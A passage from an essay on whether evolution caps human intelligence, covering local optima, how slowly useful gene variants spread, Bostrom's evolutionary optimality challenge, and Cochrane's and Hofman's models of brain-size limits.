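Evolution can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse although a larger one would make them better. The appendix may be an example. Losing it completely might have helped our ancestors, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection may have kept it from shrinking away.

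A better arrangement of the brain might similarly need two genetic changes that are each harmful alone. An engineer could make both at once, but few people would have both naturally. If one person in 1,000 carries each change, only about one in a million carries both. If the genes are on different chromosomes, even that person would usually pass both to only a quarter of their children.

Evolution can also be slow. If a variant gives its carriers a 0.1 percent advantage, the time it takes to spread from 0.01 percent of a population to 50 percent is:

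ln(9,999) ÷ 0.001 ≈ 9,200 generations

That is about 230,000 years for humans, which is most of the time *Homo sapiens* has existed. The figure is correct only for a variant that helps in a single copy, although the chapter describes the variant as recessive, meaning that it helps only people with two copies. A recessive variant would take about 10 million generations, because at first almost nobody would have two copies. Many useful variants could therefore be rare today because they are new or recessive. This would help explain why nobody has ever had the combination that Hsu describes.

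### How much the challenge can settle

The bioethicists Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected that the challenge assumes evolution produces the best possible design. Bostrom and colleagues replied that the challenge is meant to find where evolution falls short. If we overrate evolution, we will reject some changes that would have worked, but we will not accept more bad ones.

That is a fair reply, but a good answer to the challenge only explains why evolution would not have produced a better brain if one is possible. It doesn't show that one is possible. Explanations about the lives of hunter-gatherers are also easy to invent and hard to test. The challenge is therefore more useful for judging arguments about limits than for predicting what genetic engineers could achieve. Answering it removes a reason to believe in an upper bound near humans, but we need evidence about brains and genes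 to tell whether higher intelligence is possible.

### The calculations of Cochrane and Hofman

Cochrane's team and Hofman did use evidence about brains, and reached the opposite conclusion about how much improvement is possible. They didn't rely on the absence of a smarter species, so the likelihood calculation doesn't count against them. If their models are right, they could set an upper bound, which the absence of a smarter species can't do by itself.

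Their case for diminishing returns is good, and an engineer who simply enlarged the human brain would probably be disappointed with the result.

Mind Matters (2022), a website published by the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, draws a much stronger conclusion from these models. It argues that plans to create superhuman intelligence by genetic engineering will fail if Cochrane, Hofman and the biochemist Michael Denton are right. It quotes Denton's view that the human brain may be "close to the limits of biological intelligence".

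But the models describe at most a design limit, and even that limit is well above the human brain's present size. Genetic engineering also doesn't have to make brains larger to raise intelligence. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability in people, and the 2021 chapter gives about 0.4. Squared, these correlations mean that size accounts for only about 11 to 16 percent of the variation in ability.
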